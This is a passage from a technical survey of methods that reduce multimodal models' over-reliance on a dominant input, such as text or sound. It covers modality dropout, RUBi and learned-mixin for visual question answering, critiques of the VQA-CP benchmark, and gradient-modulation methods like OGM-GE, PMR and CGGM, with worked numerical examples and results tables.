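Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, tried the opposite on models that judge a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face but depend mostly on the words. During training, they hid the text features in 15% of examples and added noise to them in another 15%. They then tested five models on two datasets with the text missing from 30% of test items. The missing text lowered F1 scores by an average of 8.4 points, compared with 9.8 without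 this training, and the drop was smaller in eight of the ten model-dataset pairs. The correlation between predicted and true sentiment became more robust to missing text in only five pairs.

With complete input, F1 fell by an average of 0.4 points and by at most 1.7. This loss is small, though Hazarika and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that there is no trade-off. Dai and colleagues cite this result as evidence that hiding the dominant input encourages a model to use the others, but the experiment does not prove this because it did not measure how much the models used voice and face when the text was present.

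In one comparison, Dai and colleagues also found reason not to expect too much from hiding the dominant input. They trained a recogniser while hiding either the whole soundtrack or the whole video, each with probability 25%. Its error rate on complete clips was 22.00%, almost the same as the 22.08% from hiding only the video on half the clips, and both were worse than the 21.14% without any dropout.

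These results suggest that hiding images at random while still training the model to give the original answer would probably make text over-reliance worse, because without the image the model could lower its loss only by guessing better from the words. None of these experiments tested this. If the parallel with speech holds, the damage should be greatest where the text is incomplete or misleading, just as losing lip-reading matters most in a noisy room. The inference applies less to schemes that hide both inputs equally often, which still strengthened the image encoder's training in the dog classifier.

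### Hiding whichever input is ahead

A designer may not know in advance which input will dominate, and the dominant input can change during training. Adaptive modality dropout tracks which input is dominant throughout training and drops that input more often.

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, do this with a method called On-the-fly Prediction Modulation. At each step the program estimates the probability that each modality alone would give to the correct class. With two modalities, it divides one total by the other to get a ratio ρ. If ρ is above 1 for a modality, the program hides that modality at the next step with probability

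q = q_base × (1 + λ × tanh(ρ − 1))

and otherwise never hides it. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the lead grows. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips of human actions, both constants were 0.5. Audio led throughout, so the program hid it at least half the time and never hid the picture.

Accuracy on complete input rose from 63.0 to 67.0% on Kinetics-Sounds and from 66.9 to 75.1% on CREMA-D, a set of clips of people speaking with different emotions. ModDrop, which uses fixed probabilities, reached 65.9 and 69.9%. On VGGSound, a larger collection of sound events, the adaptive model started behind the ordinarily trained one and later overtook it, as one would expect if the method first slows learning from the input that is learned faster. But the adaptive method differs from ModDrop in both which input it hides and how the rate varies. Testing a fixed rate applied only to the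 leading input would have separated the effects of these two changes.

Wei and colleagues also tested on one sentiment dataset that includes text, where accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.6%. They reported only overall accuracy, so the result does not show whether the model relied less on the text.

The MBCD method of Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization*, uses a similar step to limit over-reliance early in training. Its task is domain generalisation, in which a model must work on kinds of data absent from its training set, such as cartoons after training on people and animals. The program calculates each modality's confidence, the average probability it gives to its own top answer, and compares it with the others' to get a ratio r. The probability of hiding a modality is

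p = tanh(max(r − 1, 0))

If audio has a confidence of 0.8 and motion 0.5, then r is 1.6 for audio, and the program hides audio 54% of the time and never hides motion. As the two confidences get closer, the probability falls smoothly to zero. The measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so the program will also hide an input whose answers are confident but wrong.

MBCD combines this step with others, including distillation and averaging the model's weights during training. Two ablations (experiments that remove or swap one component) isolate the effect of dropout. In recognising kitchen actions from sound and motion, weight averaging alone raised accuracy from 56.47% to 60.94%, and adding adaptive dropout raised it to 61.59%. In the test with people, animals and cartoons, which also used sound and motion, MBCD scored 57.43% without dropout, 58.88% with a fixed dropout rate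 of 50%, and 59.48% with the adaptive rule.

Fixed dropout, which ignores which input is ahead, therefore accounted for 1.45 of the 2.05 points gained in the second test, and the adaptive rule added the other 0.60. The adaptive rule did better than fixed dropout on animals and cartoons and slightly worse on people, but with only three training runs per figure, a difference of that size could be chance.

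## Discounting questions that can be answered without the picture: visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. The question is usually the dominant input, but dropping it during training makes little sense because the model needs to know what is being asked. The methods in this section therefore keep both inputs and change the weight of each training example. They give an example less weight if the question alone reveals the answer, and more if the question suggests a wrong one.

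Models can answer many questions correctly without the picture. On VQA v2, long the standard dataset, a model that saw only the question was right 43% of the time. The dataset's creators had tried to prevent this by pairing each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers. But the training and test questions had the same answer frequencies, so learning to answer "tennis" to most questions beginning "What sport" improved a model's test accuracy.

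### A test with different answer frequencies

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the data to remove this benefit. They grouped questions by their first few words and answer, then put each group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. In the resulting benchmark, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

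The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.0% on VQA v2 to 16.0% on VQA-CP v2, which is built from the same questions. Models that also received the picture fell by similar amounts. Stacked Attention Networks dropped from 52.0% to 25.0%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge from 59.7% to 36.3%. Over-reliance accounts for only part of this drop, since even a model that weighed the picture sensibly against the answer patterns it learned in training would lose some accuracy when those patterns became misleading.

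### RUBi: masking the answer scores

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, added a second, question-only branch to the network during training. The main model gives each candidate answer a score. The branch reads the question and produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main model's scores before the program computes the loss:

masked score = score(image, question) × mask(question)

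Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" and the possible answers are yellow, green and white. Most bananas in the training set are yellow, so the mask is 0.9 for yellow and 0.2 each for green and white. The main model, which uses the picture, gives the right answer a score of 3 and the others a score of 1.

| Banana in the picture | Scores (yellow, green, white) | Masked scores | Loss without mask | Loss with mask |
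|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3, 1, 1 | 2.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Green | 1, 3, 1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The main model is equally confident in both cases, but with the mask, the loss is about seven times as high for the green banana as for the yellow one.

The gradient gives a fuller picture. The slope of the loss for an answer's score is

mask × (masked probability − target)

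where the target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. For the green banana, the mask raises the slope on the "yellow" score from 0.11 to 0.40, but it shrinks the slope on the "green" score from 0.21 to 0.13 in size. In this example, the extra loss mainly teaches the model to stop saying "yellow".

The branch also has its own loss, which trains it to predict the answer from the question. That loss does not update the question encoder, which the branch shares with the main model. After training, Cadene and colleagues discard the branch and use the unmasked scores.

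RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.5 to 47.1%, averaged over five runs. Resampling the training questions so that answers were evenly distributed within each question type reached 42.1%, so rebalancing the answers can account for a good part of such a gain. There was little evidence that RUBi improved the models' attention to the image. Cadene and colleagues compared the models' attention maps with records of where people looked, and with RUBi the correlation went from 0.431 to 0.443 in their own model, from 0.191 to 0.210 in a second and from 0.449 to 0.446 in a third.

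### Learned-mixin: deciding when to trust the question

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a separate model on nothing but the question type. They freeze it and combine its probabilities b with the main model's probabilities p during training:

combined = softmax(log p + g × log b)

Softmax rescales the results to sum to 1. With g fixed at 1, this amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities. Suppose the question-type model gives yellow 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, while the main model still gives all three colours equal probability. The combined probability of yellow is then 0.8, so the error is 0.2 if the banana is yellow and 0.9 if it is green. Without the question-type model, both errors would be 0.67.

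The fixed product barely helped on VQA-CP, scoring 39.9% against 39.2% for ordinary training. In experiments with artificial data, Clark and colleagues found that a main model that could detect when the bias was unreliable learned to cancel it out, which distorted its own answers. Learned-mixin, in which the network sets g for each example, raised accuracy to 48.7%. The value of g was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was the usual "2", and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17.

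The network can also set g near zero everywhere and absorb the bias. The variant learned-mixin+H discourages this by penalizing the entropy (evenness) of the bias term, and it reached 52.1%. Clark and colleagues caution that they chose the penalty's strength using the test set. They also note that both versions effectively reduce the training data, since the main model learns little from examples that can already be solved using the bias.

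### The cost on ordinary questions

The table compares accuracy on VQA-CP v2 with accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 validation set. The first two rows come from Cadene and colleagues. The others use UpDn, a network that attends to detected objects, and come from two later papers, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) and *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021).

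| Main model | Training | VQA-CP v2 (%) | VQA v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi's baseline | Ordinary | 38.5 | 63.1 |
| RUBi's baseline | RUBi | 47.1 | 61.2 |
| UpDn | Ordinary | 39.7 | 63.5 |
| UpDn | RUBi | 44.2 | 61.9 |
| UpDn | Learned-mixin | 48.8 | 63.3 |
| UpDn | Learned-mixin+H | 52.0 | 56.4 |

RUBi loses a little under two points on ordinary data, and learned-mixin loses almost nothing until the entropy penalty is added. With the penalty it loses seven points, but that figure may be too pessimistic, because Dancette and colleagues lost only 2.4 when they ran the method themselves. However, each row describes two separately trained models, one for each dataset, which hides part of the loss.

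### Exploiting the reversal

Teney and colleagues noticed that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's test set are roughly the inverse of those in its training set. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test. They built a guesser that ignores the picture, counts how often each answer follows each question type in training, and picks answers with probability inversely proportional to those counts. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions, 49.3% on number questions, and almost zero on all others. On yes/no and number questions, RUBi scored 68.7% and 20.3%, and learned-mixin+H scored 72.6% and 31.1%.

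A second baseline used an ordinary trained UpDn but discarded its top-scoring answer to every question. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43.0% to 82.4%.

RUBi and learned-mixin are less crude, but they still discourage answers that were common in training. When a question has only two plausible answers and their frequencies are reversed in the test set, lowering the score of the common one is enough to produce the right one. RUBi's results fit this explanation closely. Its accuracy rose from 42.9 to 68.7% on yes/no questions and from 12.8 to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on the remaining questions, which have many possible answers. VQA-CP also has no validation set, so most researchers tuned their methods on the test set, which favours the settings that best exploit the reversal.

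To measure how much accuracy is lost on questions like those in training, Teney and colleagues set aside 8,000 questions from VQA-CP's own training set. They then trained UpDn with a simple penalty that pushed it to give a question's original answer a low probability when the question was paired with a picture from another question. With the penalty at its strongest setting, the model scored 55.4% on the VQA-CP test, above all the published methods they listed, but its accuracy on the 8,000 held-out questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, showed a loss of only 2.7 points. The last column of the table above may therefore understate how much accuracy the models in the column before it lost.

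Some of the improvement was real. When Teney and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, a milder penalty raised test accuracy from 46.0 to 48.0% and lowered held-out accuracy from 59.1 to 56.9%. They consider this a sign of generalisation, though the gain is much smaller than the headline gains. They recommend judging methods on these questions and testing the same trained model on both kinds of data.

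### Gains from random visual cues

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined a different family of remedies. HINT and SCR train the model so that its answer depends more on the parts of a picture that people have marked as important. If these methods work as intended, it should matter which parts people mark.

Shrestha and colleagues trained UpDn with the original annotations, with inverted ones that marked the unimportant regions, and with random ones.

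| Cues | HINT, VQA-CP v2 (%) | SCR, VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Ordinary training scored 40.1%, so every version gained eight or nine points, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods act as regularisers, which keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here, the models relied less on the training set's answer frequencies, which helped only because the test set had different ones.

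They tested this with a penalty that uses no information about the pictures. It pushed the scores of all answers, including the right one, towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples. Accuracy on VQA-CP reached 48.9%, while accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 64.4% to 62.6%.

Training with human cues did make models base correct answers on a relevant region more often, but they still did so for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that such methods were never tested fairly, because the image features often lacked the content that the annotations pointed to. In their experiments, the methods worked much better when the features contained that content.

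Shrestha and colleagues did not test RUBi or learned-mixin with these controls, so the result applies to them only by analogy. Still, the penalty with no visual information scored higher than RUBi on the same main model.

### Rare answers under natural frequencies

Two later benchmarks leave the training data unchanged and pick out cases where the usual answer is wrong. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) used GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real photographs. It scored rare answers, such as "blue" for the colour of a rose, separately from common ones. UpDn scored 42.1% on rare answers and 49.1% on common ones. Adding RUBi lowered these scores to 35.7% and 40.8%, and adding learned-mixin, without the entropy penalty, lowered them to 32.2% and 35.9%.

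The gap between common and rare answers shrank from 7.0 points to 5.1 and 3.7, but only because accuracy fell more on common answers than on rare ones. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch at test time, accuracy on rare answers returned to 42.1%. The branch had evidently taken over knowledge that the main model needed for rare answers too.

Dancette and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the RUBi paper, searched VQA v2 for simple rules that predict the answer. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right for 98% of matching training examples, but it fails when the question is about a soccer field in the background. They collected 63,298 validation questions on which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. UpDn scored 33.9% on these questions, compared with 32.3% after RUBi training and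 34.3% with learned-mixin+H. However, learned-mixin+H lost 3.6 points on the easier questions.

About 90% of the rules combine words with objects in the picture. RUBi's question-only branch can't represent these rules, so this benchmark partly tests for a problem RUBi wasn't designed to fix. That limitation is a weaker excuse for Kervadec and colleagues' result, because the common answers in their test do depend on the question.

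### What carried over to multimodal language models

VQA-CP is now difficult to use because it rearranges VQA v2, and a model trained on VQA v2 has already seen many of the test questions. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) raises this problem for LXMERT, one of the pretrained models in the TRAVLR experiments. The paper reports that LXMERT scored 41.2%, little better than UpDn, when trained from scratch to avoid the leak.

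The problem has outlasted the benchmark. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that strong expectations from the wording can still override visual evidence in five vision-language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. *VTK-Bench* (2026) distinguishes this language prior from a tendency to rely on text supplied in the prompt, such as a false caption. RUBi and learned-mixin address only the language prior.

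The closest current counterpart to the question-only branch is in Chen and Li's *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026). While fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on instructions about pictures, they tracked how much the probability of the reference answer rose with and without the picture. The two curves were nearly identical, which they take as evidence that the improvement came from text. That conclusion is too strong, because both probabilities would also rise if the model were only learning the expected style and length of an answer.

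Their remedy uses the model itself as the question-only branch. It adds a penalty proportional to

|log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))|

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of answer y given only the text x, and π_ref is the same probability before fine-tuning. The penalty discourages the model from changing what it would say without the picture. Most of the resulting changes on LLaVA-1.5-7B were under one point. The score on MMMU, a set of exam questions with pictures, rose from 35.7 to 37.2, while the score on another general benchmark, SEED, fell from 66.2 to 65.9. These are small gains on general tests, and they say little about whether the model now follows the picture when the wording points elsewhere.

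Robot-control models can have the opposite problem and rely too much on vision. *LangForce* (2026) therefore adds a branch that predicts the action from the camera view alone, and blocks that branch's training gradient from reaching the shared network so that the network does not learn the visual shortcut.

Other methods correct the prior at test time. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, choose between captions t for an image i using the score

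P(t | i) / P(t)^α

Here P(t) is the probability of the caption without a particular image, and α sets how much of this prior to remove. The best α is 0 if captions are as frequent in the test as in training, and 1 if all captions are equally likely in the test. Removing the prior helped on benchmarks with plausible wrong captions. On benchmarks where the wrong captions were scrambled sentences, the prior was useful, and even a model that ignored the image did well.

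By the same formula, the best α is 2 if test frequencies are the inverse of training frequencies. VQA-CP was therefore unusual in rewarding models for preferring answers that had been rare in training, rather than for being neutral.

Many test-time methods estimate the prior by running the model again on a corrupted picture and subtracting the result. *MAGIC* (2026) argues that this also removes some of the picture's contribution, and that a fixed correction applies even to answers that do not need one. Its method restores some of the lost visual evidence and uses how clearly the model prefers each answer to determine whether to correct it.

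## Slowing the faster learner: gradient modulation in audio-visual classification

Gradient modulation adjusts how much each encoder's parameters change at a training step, whereas RUBi and learned-mixin adjust how much each training example counts. Most work on gradient modulation trains networks to recognise actions, events or emotions from the sound and picture of short video clips.

This line of work began with *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2020), in which Wang, Tran and Feiszli found that a network trained on several inputs together can be less accurate than the best network trained on just one of them. Since the joint network has more information, the fault presumably lies in the training. They concluded that modalities learn and overfit at different rates, so no single schedule suits them all. Their remedy, gradient blending, gives each modality its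 own classifier and loss alongside the joint one and trains on a weighted sum of the losses. A loss gets more weight if progress on it carries over to held-out data, and less if that progress mostly reflects overfitting. The method is effective but slow; in a comparison by Wei and colleagues, it made training take 1.5 times as long.

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, looked for a method that needs less computation. They also showed that the problem occurs even when the joint network beats both single-input networks, as it did on VGGSound. When they froze the joint network's encoders and trained a new classifier on each one's features, both did worse than encoders trained separately, and the picture encoder was further behind than the sound encoder.

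### From a lead in confidence to a smaller step

Their method is OGM-GE, short for on-the-fly gradient modulation with generalisation enhancement. The network's last layer reads the sound and picture features side by side, so its output is the sum of a sound part, a picture part and a constant (the bias). From each part, with half the bias, the program computes s, the probability that this modality alone gives to the correct class. The totals over the current batch of examples give the same ratio ρ that adaptive dropout uses:

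ρ_sound = Σ s_sound / Σ s_picture

The ratio for the picture is the inverse. If a modality's ratio is above 1, the program multiplies the gradient of its encoder by

k = 1 − tanh(α × ρ)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The other encoder keeps its full gradient.

The 2024 extension by Wei and colleagues uses a different formula:

k = 1 − α × tanh(ρ − 1)

with any negative value set to 0. The change matters most when the two inputs are nearly level. With α at 0.5, the 2022 formula cuts the leader's gradient to 54% as soon as it is ahead at all, while the 2024 formula starts from no cut and tightens as the lead grows.

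The last step adds noise. Each batch is a random sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, and there is evidence that this noise helps networks generalise. Multiplying the gradient by k multiplies the variance of the noise by k². Peng and colleagues therefore add random noise with the original variance, which brings the total to k² + 1 times the original, higher than it was before the scaling. They also add this noise to the encoder that was never slowed, which doubles the variance of its gradient noise.

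### One update with numbers

In the earlier dog example, the text logit is 3 and the image logit is 0.2. The caption alone therefore gives "dog" a probability of 0.953, and the photograph alone gives it 0.550. If this example is the whole batch, ρ for the text is the ratio of these probabilities, 1.73. With α at 0.5, the shrinking factor k is 0.30 under the 2022 formula and 0.69 under the 2024 one.

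Both encoders share an error of 0.039. This example uses one weight in each encoder that changes that encoder's logit one for one, a learning rate of 0.1 and no added noise.

| Training | Text weight moves by | Image weight moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0039 | 0.0039 |
| 2022 formula | 0.0012 | 0.0039 |
| 2024 formula | 0.0027 | 0.0039 |

The image encoder gets exactly the same update in every row. Slowing the text encoder does nothing for it at this step.

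Slowing the text encoder helps by delaying the fall in error, which gives the image encoder longer to learn. Suppose the text logit normally grows 15 times as fast as the image logit, which is how they reached 3 and 0.2. With k held at 0.3 from the start, the text logit grows only 4.5 times as fast. When the sum reaches 3.2 and the error has fallen to 0.039, the image logit is 3.2 / 5.5 = 0.58 instead of 0.20. Getting there takes 2.9 times as many steps. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues' accuracy curves show networks trained with OGM-GE starting behind ordinary ones and finishing ahead.

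### How much of the gain is balance

The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks that concatenate the audio and visual features. The 2022 columns come from Peng and colleagues and the 2024 columns from Wei and colleagues.

| Training | CREMA-D, 2022 | Kinetics-Sounds, 2022 | CREMA-D, 2024 | Kinetics-Sounds, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 52.5 | – | 61.4 | 49.9 |
| Picture only | 41.9 | – | 50.9 | 46.7 |
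| Joint, ordinary | 51.7 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 63.0 |
| Gradient blending | 56.8 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| Shrinking without noise | 59.0 | 61.1 | – | – |
| Shrinking with noise | 61.9 | 62.3 | 74.6 | 65.4 |

In 2022 tests on CREMA-D, the joint network did slightly worse than the sound-only network, as Wang, Tran and Feiszli would have predicted, and OGM-GE improved the joint network by 10.2 points. On Kinetics-Sounds the gain was 2.5 points, though another table in the same paper lists 3.3. Gradient blending did about as well as OGM-GE on Kinetics-Sounds in the 2022 tests and better in 2024 tests, so the main advantage of OGM-GE on that dataset is that it adds only about 1% to training time.

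Peng and colleagues raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 51.8 to 60.2% by adding the noise to ordinary training, without shrinking any gradients, so noise alone can produce most of the headline gain. Shrinking gradients without noise also raised accuracy, by 7.3 points. The two effects therefore overlap heavily, and some of the apparent improvement in balance may be ordinary regularisation. Results with random visual cues raised the same suspicion in visual question answering.

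The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, repeated the experiment with one video frame per clip, as in the original. OGM-GE reached 62.5%, close to the published 61.9%, but their ordinary joint network reached 60.3% rather than the original 51.7%, so the gain was about two points. With three frames per clip, the gain was 7.5 points.

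On VGGSound, OGM-GE improved both the audio and the visual encoder, and the visual encoder improved more. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the improved encoders still do not surpass the best separately trained ones. They suspect that adjusting the optimisation is not enough to solve the problem and that better fusion methods or architectures are also needed.

### Dropping the leader's features instead

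The adaptive dropout of Wei and colleagues is a stronger intervention than gradient modulation, because hiding the faster-learning modality immediately raises the weaker encoder's error, while slowing it does not. Dropout scored slightly higher in most of their comparisons, by 0.5 points on CREMA-D and 1.6 on Kinetics-Sounds.

Using both methods together gave 76.7% on CREMA-D and 68.0% on Kinetics-Sounds, but only 53.3% on VGGSound, which is lower than either method alone. Wei and colleagues suggest that the two interfere with each other, because hiding an input changes the lead that the gradient rule relies on.

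### Why not speed up the slower input?

In the dog classifier, slowing the text to 30% of its speed or speeding up the image 3.3 times makes the ratio of speeds 4.5 to 1, and the image logit ends at 0.58 either way. But when Wei and colleagues enlarged the weaker encoder's gradient, CREMA-D accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 67.2%, whereas shrinking the stronger encoder's gradient raised it to 74.6%. Something missing from the dog classifier must explain the difference, possibly just the size of the factors or of the training steps.

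In *PMR*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern and proposed that the weaker encoder's gradient also points in a poor direction. They compared the gradient each encoder got from the joint prediction with the one it would get from its own predictions. The angle between the two widened sharply during training but stayed below 90 degrees, so the joint gradient still helped somewhat.

The shared error signal makes this plausible. Photographs whose captions already give the right answer add almost nothing to the image encoder's gradient, and multiplying that gradient by three does not increase their share of it.

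Fan and colleagues therefore give the slower encoder a loss of its own. For each class, they average the encoder's features over a sample of training examples to get a single vector, called a prototype. The extra loss pulls each example's features towards the prototype of the right class and away from the others, without using the other modality. In the first few epochs, a second term discourages the faster encoder from making confident predictions too early.

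On CREMA-D this raised accuracy from 53.2% to 61.1%, compared with 57.7% for OGM-GE in the same set-up. Nearly all of the gain came from the prototype loss. Sound dominated the joint training even though it scored only 54.4% alone, against 58.0% for the picture, so the input that a network learns fastest is evidently not always the one that gives the highest accuracy by itself.

This was much starker on a synthetic dataset that paired a grey image of each handwritten digit with a coloured one. Colour almost determined the digit in the training set but was only weakly related to it in the test set. A network trained on the grey images alone scored 99.3%, while one trained on both scored 58.4%. PMR raised the latter score to 77.2%, recovering a little under half of the loss. Among these experiments, this is the closest parallel to text over-reliance, because the dominant input is misleading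 at test time.

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning*, also correct the direction, with a method called CGGM. They attach a small classifier to each encoder and track how much its accuracy changes from one training step to the next. Each encoder's gradient is then multiplied by

B = ρ × (sum of the other modalities' improvements) / (sum of all improvements)

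where ρ is now a fixed constant. If text improves by 3 points and sound and video by 1 each, then with ρ at 1 the factor is 0.4 for text and 0.8 for the other two. The formula looks fragile, because accuracy on small batches can also fall. With changes of +3, −1 and −1, the factor for text is −2, which would push its encoder in the wrong direction.

For the direction, they add a term to the loss:

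L_direction = (1/M) × Σ (|B| − B × cos(g_joint, g_single))

The sum runs over the M modalities. g_joint is the gradient of the joint classifier, g_single is the gradient of one modality's own classifier, and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way. The term is small when the joint gradient aligns with every modality's own gradient, and the modalities that have improved least get the most weight.

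Guo and colleagues tested the magnitude factor and the direction term separately on IEMOCAP, a set of recorded conversations in which a network has to recognise emotions from words, voice and face. Ordinary training scored 70.7%. Adding either part alone raised this to 72.4%, and adding both raised it to 73.7%. Guo and colleagues write that the magnitude factor contributed more, but the reported scores for the two parts are equal. After tuning, the full method reached 75.4%.

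CGGM has not transferred well so far. Vo and colleagues adapted it from its original Transformer to their own simpler networks, where it performed worse than ordinary training on all eight of their benchmarks, by 11 points on CREMA-D. They attribute this to the change of architecture.

### Boosting from separate probes

Vo and colleagues have another explanation for why boosting the weaker input fails. The usual measures of which input is behind come from the joint loss, so the dominant input distorts them. Their method, probe-guided gradient boosting, takes its measure from outside. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on an encoder's features, with its own gradient blocked so that it cannot affect the encoder. Every 20 steps the program trains the probes on half of a batch, tests them on the other half and updates a running average P of each one's accuracy. From these it computes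 a weakness score and a boost:

w = (P_max − P) / (P_max − P_min + ε)

s = min(1 + α × w, 2)

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program smooths s over time and multiplies the encoder's gradient by the smoothed value. The strongest encoder has w = 0, so its gradient is unchanged.

With two modalities, the boost is in effect either on or off, although Vo and colleagues say that it fades as the inputs become balanced. The weaker modality's score is the gap divided by the gap plus ε, which is close to 1 unless the gap is about as small as ε. In a run that they monitored on CREMA-D, sound was ahead at 499 of 500 checks, so a fixed rule that always boosted the picture would have done almost the same thing.

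The table shows their accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. CMU-MOSI and CH-SIMS are collections of clips, and the network judges the sentiment of the speaker in each clip from words, voice and face.

| Training | CREMA-D, 3 frames | Kinetics-Sounds | CMU-MOSI | CH-SIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.59 | 79.05 | 72.42 | 70.42 |
| OGM-GE | 69.14 | 77.25 | 72.68 | 72.47 |
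| Boost | 62.72 | 79.17 | 71.89 | 69.80 |
| OGM-GE and boost | 71.45 | 77.33 | 72.60 | 72.43 |

On CREMA-D, the boost alone added 1.1 points, less than its variation between runs. Boosting therefore didn't work by itself even with an independent measure, which is evidence against distorted measures as the main explanation. The boost did help when added to OGM-GE, by 2.3 points here and by 1.6 in a larger comparison with 15 runs per condition.

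The combination also changed the encoders. Vo and colleagues trained new probes on the finished networks and found that accuracy from the picture features was 9.4 points higher than after ordinary training, while accuracy from the sound features was only 0.8 points lower. The gap between them shrank from about 12.5 points to 2.3. As with modality dropout, though, the network may still give the picture little weight when sound and picture disagree.

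On Kinetics-Sounds, OGM-GE lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The encoders were pretrained on a large image collection and their probes differed by less than 4 points, so there was little imbalance to correct. The worst result was on AVE, a set of about 4,000 clips of everyday events. With encoders trained from scratch, the combination scored 4.6 points below ordinary training, while the boost alone scored slightly above it. Vo and colleagues conclude that slowing either encoder is harmful when both are still undertrained. Other experiments give reason to doubt that equal balance is the right target.

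### When text is the faster learner

Most of these results come from audio-visual models, so they apply to text over-reliance only by analogy. The few tests in which text was the dominant input gave mixed results.

Guo and colleagues' results on IEMOCAP are the most encouraging. The table shows how accurately each encoder's features predicted the emotion.

| Training | Voice | Face | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
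| Each input separately | 52.2 | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| Joint, ordinary | 50.6 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Joint, CGGM | 55.0 | 56.8 | 67.4 |

Ordinary joint training left the voice and face encoders about 1.5 points behind separately trained ones. CGGM put them two to three points ahead without making the text encoder worse. On VGGSound, OGM-GE had not raised the encoders above their separately trained counterparts.

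On the two sentiment datasets in Vo and colleagues' table, where text is also dominant, the boost did not help. They found that the voice and face features had hardly changed, and suspect that these inputs carry little useful information. If so, the heavy reliance on text is mostly justified, and balancing has little to correct. Their method cannot distinguish in advance between an undertrained input and an uninformative one.

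The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is another part of the explanation. Plain stochastic gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common alternative that Vo and colleagues used for the sentiment data, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If a method multiplies every gradient by 1.5, Adam soon cancels most of the increase. On CMU-MOSI, multiplying the voice encoder's gradients by an average of 1.48 enlarged its weight updates by a factor of only 1.17. With plain gradient descent, the boost reached the weights and added 1.7 points to accuracy, but the set-up was untuned and scored below 58%.

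Adam should likewise divide out the effect of shrinking a gradient. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, OGM-GE gained 10.2 points on CREMA-D with plain gradient descent and 4.9 with Adam. This matters for multimodal language models because developers usually train them with Adam or a similar optimizer. A method that adds a new term to the loss, as PMR and CGGM do, is less affected because Adam cannot simply divide the term out.

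A fixed strength may also be wrong for parts of training. Yin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Gradient Modulation in Multimodal Regression*, studied networks that predict a number instead of a class. They started from MMPareto, which merges each encoder's joint and single-input gradients and multiplies the result by a constant. They saved a network at several points while training it on eye scans, then resumed from each point with the constant set between half and twice its normal value. When they resumed from step 665, a larger constant gave better results 40 steps later, but from step 760 a smaller one did.

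Their method adjusts the constant during training. It moves the weights slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient, measures how much the loss changes, and raises the constant when the change is larger than recent changes. The adjustment went in the better direction at all four points they examined, which is a small sample.

On CMU-MOSI, Yin and colleagues' method predicted sentiment, on a scale from −3 to 3, with an average error of 0.943, compared with 0.956 for a network that used only the text. The six other balancing methods they tried, including MMPareto, all did worse than text alone, with errors between 0.958 and 1.104. The adjustable constant can't account for all of the new method's small improvement, because they also trained each encoder separately before joining them. In the eye-scan experiments, much of the improvement came from that first stage. After it, one encoder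 on its own had a mean squared error of 2.87, compared with 4.64 for ordinary joint training and 2.50 for the complete method.

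## Balancing text and image classifiers: memes, food photographs and medical scans

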